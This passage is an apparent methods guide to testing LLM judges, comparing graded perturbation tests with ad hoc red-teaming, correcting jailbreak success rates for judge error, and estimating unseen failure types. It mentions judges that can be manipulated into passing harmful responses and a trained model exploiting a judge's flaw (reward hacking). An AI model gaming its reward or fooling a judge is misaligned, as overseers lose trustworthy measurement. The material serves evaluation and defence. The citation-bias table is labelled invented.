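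The tester should handle unreadable replies the same way the software will when the judge is in use. If the software rejects any answer without a readable verdict, the tester should count unreadable replies as rejections. If it repeats the call, the test should too. A tester who doesn't know what the software will do can report the result under both extremes, as Huang and Zhang did. Their main effects in the fixed answer formats kept the same sign under the worst case.

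Counting unreadable replies as neutral may be cautious for only half of the comparison between clean and noisy texts. Ryu and colleagues had only 35 such replies, all from Gemma, and counted them as neutral so that they could not add to the findings of bias. That works when the unreadable reply is about a noisy text. But if it is about the clean text, a biased verdict on the noisy version would count as a new finding of bias.

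Missing replies also change which texts the tester compares. If the judge fails to give readable verdicts on long summaries only at high doses, the high-dose average comes mostly from short ones. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found a similar false effect in a study of bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. The wording of the instructions seemed to change how models treated different racial groups, but the two wordings had different sets of applications. When the researchers compared only applications that appeared under both, the estimated differences were −0.01 and −0.02, with intervals that included zero. A tester can recalculate the curve using only texts with a readable verdict at every dose, although these may be the easier texts.

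The test texts can also lose material before the judge reads them. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a model wrote false answers in Turkish and English for judges to compare with true ones. The researchers had set a limit on output length for both the judges and the writing model, and it cut some of the false answers down to a few words. These damaged items produced a statistically robust difference of 32 points between the languages. Repeating the judging would only have confirmed the difference, because the judges would have received the same truncated answers. Recording the length of every generated text, and whether the model stopped because it had reached the limit, would have exposed the fault before judging began.

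## Graded tests compared with ad hoc red-teaming

A graded test measures how often a judge fails when a text contains a known amount of a feature chosen before the test starts. Red-teamers instead try whatever they think might make the judge fail, look at the result and decide what to try next, so they can find failures nobody had considered.

### Why a red-team count is not a failure rate

Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts to get a judge to prefer a wrong answer, and 12 succeed. Reporting a failure rate of 2.4%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 4.1%, would be correct if the team had drawn the 500 answers at random from those the judge grades in use. But the team chose them deliberately, and probably chose many of the later ones based on how earlier ones turned out.

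Suppose all 12 failures involve the same feature, and the judge fails half the time when that feature is present. If one real answer in 10,000 has the feature, it will cause one failure in 20,000 answers. If one in five has it, it will cause one failure in ten. The red team could find 12 failures in either case, so the count shows that failures exist but not how common they are in use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and consider it valuable, but they object to comparing success rates that mean different things.

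The way attempts are counted can greatly change an attack's success rate. In one published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, one attack method effectively succeeded if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the other got only one reply. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial rather than a hundred. If ten searchers work separately and six find a failure, 60% is a fair estimate of how often such a search succeeds, but not of how often the judge fails in use.

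### What a clean result covers

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that bugs often escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources. Kaur shows how to weigh such a result by how often the same kind of search finds a failure in a system known to be faulty and how often it reports one in an acceptable system.

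Suppose a red-team search reports a fault in 90% of faulty judges and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely for an acceptable judge as for a faulty one, so it divides the odds of a fault by nine. If the search instead reports a fault in 85% of acceptable judges, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.5. A tester can estimate the detection rate for faulty judges by having the red team search a judge with a deliberately planted weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories often have suitable reference models but almost never report this rate.

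Kaur calculates that one clean search with rates of 90% and 10% provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark, when the benchmark is used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

A graded test with no failures covers only the kinds of perturbations, doses and items that were in it. With no failures in 520 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. If those trials used news summaries with one to eight false statements, the bound doesn't apply to medical summaries, or to false statements that the writer attributes to an expert. Kaur points out that a kind of text can be almost absent from a test and still make up most of what a system processes in use. To apply the bound to texts in use, the tester needs a separate reason to think they are like the tested ones.

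### Repeatability, realism and cost

A second tester who reruns a graded test on the same texts with the same judge configuration should get a similar curve. Red-team results depend much more on who searches and what instructions they are given. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured the effect of instructions alone. They adapted the instructions from five real exercises to three kinds of harm, each specified at three levels of precision, which gave 45 versions. One model then used each version to attack five models, including itself.

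The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. These differences may partly reflect other features of the five originals, because all versions of an original either had examples or lacked them. The researchers did vary the kind of harm deliberately, and it affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of model under attack. They conclude that finding few harms of one kind is evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

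The results of structured testing also depend on which tests are chosen. Ludwick and Hsiao's custom tests found faults in professionalism and toxicity judges where a fixed test library found none. But anyone can check a written list of tests for gaps.

Both methods can use unrealistic texts. Red-teamers often write strange inputs on purpose, and graded testers damage texts artificially. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled each other roughly three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the attack prompts resemble real attacks.

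A third option is to replay real material. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model before release, alongside red-teaming and targeted evaluations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that replaying conversations correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 92% of cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deliberately challenging prompts did worse on the cases where both methods could be compared. For smaller changes, replaying had the lower error in only two of five categories. Someone replacing an AI judge could similarly have the new judge grade a random sample of past answers, then have people check the answers on which the old and new judges disagree.

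Graded tests require a predictable amount of computation and review. Dev and colleagues give the example of eight tests on ten samples, which takes 80 calls to generate, and someone then has to review the 80 altered texts. A full response curve needs many more. Red-teaming mainly takes people's time, and the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. A search may find a serious fault in the first hour or nothing in two weeks, so it is hard to decide in advance how much time to allow.

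### Unknown faults and opponents who adapt

Red-teaming is better than graded tests at finding features that nobody had listed, and combinations of features that only cause a failure together. A judge might not be swayed by an invented statistic or a confident tone alone, but accept a false claim that has both. Testing every pair among 30 features would take 435 experiments, while a red-teamer who notices the judge wavering can investigate immediately.

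Ad hoc red-teaming is also better than graded tests at finding worst cases. Suppose a judge catches 99% of false answers but accepts any answer that contains a certain odd phrase. If nobody writes the phrase, the flaw hardly matters. But if the judge supplies the reward for training a model, the model may hit on the phrase by chance and end up using it in every answer. A judge's worst case therefore matters more than its average when people are trying to fool it or a model is being trained on its scores.

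A fixed list of graded tests is weak protection against an opponent, who can switch to a feature that isn't on the list. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming within organisations, reports that defence teams who know the test categories often strengthen the system against them beforehand. Red-teamers then feel pressure to find something new instead of examining known weaknesses thoroughly. Graded tests are useful for examining those known weaknesses.

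Red-teamers can also overlook small effects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher when they mentioned a minority religion. The effect was clear over 2,500 applications, but somebody comparing ten pairs by hand would probably have missed it. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't have helped much either, because it gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

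### Reporting results when a judge counts the successes

Red teams that make thousands of attempts usually have a judge decide which ones succeeded, so the judge's errors affect the reported success rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) compared four such judges with human labels on 596 model responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also labelled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

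| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

People labelled about 45% of the responses harmful, but a reader who sees only "8%" can't tell that the judge missed five out of six of them. The three general-purpose judges were small models, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so stronger judges may do much better. Gao also found that someone trying to mislead the judges could get all four to pass harmful responses.

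Gao recommends naming the judge, reporting its precision and recall on human-labelled responses from the same data, giving a corrected rate beside the raw one, and checking whether the judge withstands manipulation. The correction multiplies the raw rate by the precision. This works for the classifier on these responses, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%. It doesn't help with Qwen2.5-7B, because that judge's main error is missing harmful responses.

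Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, so it doesn't carry over to data with a different rate. Suppose a new defence reduces the true success rate to 5%. The classifier flags 97.4% of harmful responses and about 16% of harmless ones, so it would report a rate of 20%. Multiplying by the old precision gives 17%, still more than three times too high. A safer correction starts from the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the expected rate:

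reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.20 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16), or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on these error rates, with confidence intervals that allow for chance in both the test data and the human-labelled sample.

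The correction can still fail if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because its errors lower the first figure and raise the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against applying one set of error rates to several models without justification. When two systems are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the wrong one look better.

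### A combined procedure

No published study seems to have compared graded tests with ad hoc red-teaming on the same judges, so it is unknown which finds more faults for a given budget. Researchers could compare them fairly by planting known weaknesses in several judges and giving each method the same time and number of calls to the judges.

Some researchers already combine exploration with measurement. Anthropic has a separate tool for each. Petri holds varied conversations with a model and flags worrying behaviour. Bloom generates many scenarios for one behaviour to estimate how often it occurs. Arcuschin and colleagues put both stages into one program. A language model read 30 inputs, such as job applications, and suggested features that might affect a decision. The program then added or removed each feature in up to 2,500 inputs and corrected the results for the number of features tested.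 It found known biases, such as gender, and some that earlier manual work had not covered, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish.

For a judge, the procedure could be:

1. **Search freely.** People or models try to make the judge fail and record every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones. They can also study its ordinary mistakes. In *BiasScope* (2026), a second model reads explanations of a judge's wrong verdicts and looks for biases that aren't yet on a list.
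2. **Reduce a failure to one suspected feature.** The tester repeats the call to see whether the failure recurs, then removes or replaces one part of the text at a time until the verdict changes. *RewardExplainer* went from 50 scored pairs to six suspected features of a reward model, using counterfactual tests to filter the candidates.
3. **State the relation.** The tester writes down how the score should change, given the judge's criterion.
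4. **Build the scale.** This includes dose zero and a control series for anything that changes along with the feature, such as length.
5. **Estimate the curve on fresh items.** The original failures are unsuitable because the searchers kept them precisely because the judge got them wrong. Some were probably bad luck, so they would make the effect look too large.
6. **Return to searching.** Once the developer has changed the judge, the red team looks for new failures, and the tester reruns the old curves.

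### A judge that favours cited authorities

Suppose a red-teamer notices that a pairwise judge chose a wrong answer about nutrition because the answer mentioned a university study that doesn't exist. This is worth taking seriously. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs in which the wrong answer cited invented research. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is about chance.

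These figures don't show how much of the error the citations caused. Yin and colleagues report accuracy only for altered pairs, so there is no baseline at dose zero. They also added institutional references and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers. The tester therefore removes the jargon from the nutrition answer and finds that the judge still prefers that answer. When the tester replaces the citation with a neutral sentence of the same length, the judge chooses the correct answer, so the tester suspects the citation.

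The relation must be defined carefully because a genuine source can be a good reason to believe a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) addresses this by combining true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. For this test, the tester uses false claims and invented sources, and requires that adding a citation not make the judge choose the wrong answer more often.

The dose could be the number of citations or the standing of the person cited. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) uses four levels of expertise, which could serve as a scale for standing. A tester should keep the two scales separate. Here the dose is the number of citations, and the control series adds neutral sentences of equal length. With 200 fresh questions, seven versions of each wrong answer and both answer orders, the test takes 2,800 calls. These results are invented:

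| Sentences added to the wrong answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations: wrong answer chosen | 8% | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Neutral sentences: wrong answer chosen | 8% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

Adding one citation raises the judge's error rate by 9 points, but adding a neutral sentence raises it by 1, so the citation itself accounts for about 8. Further citations add almost nothing beyond the effect of length. Limiting answers to one citation would therefore not help, but hiding citations from the judge might.

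The tester can now estimate how much the fault matters. If 5% of the wrong answers the judge sees in use contain an invented citation, the fault adds about 0.4 points to the overall error rate. If the judge is a reward model, training may push that share towards 100%, where the fault would add 8 points.

A developer might add a warning about this bias to the judge's prompt. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, such a warning raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, while asking the judge to review its own verdict for the bias raised it to only 84.4%. But the citations were always on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%. The tester should measure the curve again with the new prompt and add pairs where the correct answer has a genuine citation. The red team then searches again and may find that the judge now trusts invented statistics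 instead.

### When to stop searching, and which method to use

Nobody can prove that a search has found every type of error, but a random sample from real use allows an estimate of how often undiscovered types occur. Suppose people check 1,000 randomly chosen verdicts, sort the errors into types, and find four types that occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing method then estimates a 4/1,000, or 0.4%, chance that the next randomly chosen verdict will show a new type of error.

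A tester who recalculates the estimated probability of unknown unknowns after every verdict, and stops when it first looks low enough, will sometimes stop too early by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The method needs random samples from expected use, or from another distribution whose relation to it is known, so it doesn't apply to inputs that red-teamers pick freely. It also doesn't protect against an opponent who deliberately looks for the remaining failures.

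| Decision | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Choosing between judges when the important errors are known | Graded test |
| Checking whether a new prompt fixed a known fault | Graded test on fresh items |
| Finding out whether a judge has weaknesses nobody has listed | Red-teaming |
| Using a judge as the reward in training | Both, repeated on the newly trained model's answers |
| Estimating how often a judge is wrong in use | Random sample of real texts with human labels |
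| Deciding when to stop looking for new kinds of error in ordinary use | Random sample, with a bound on unseen types |
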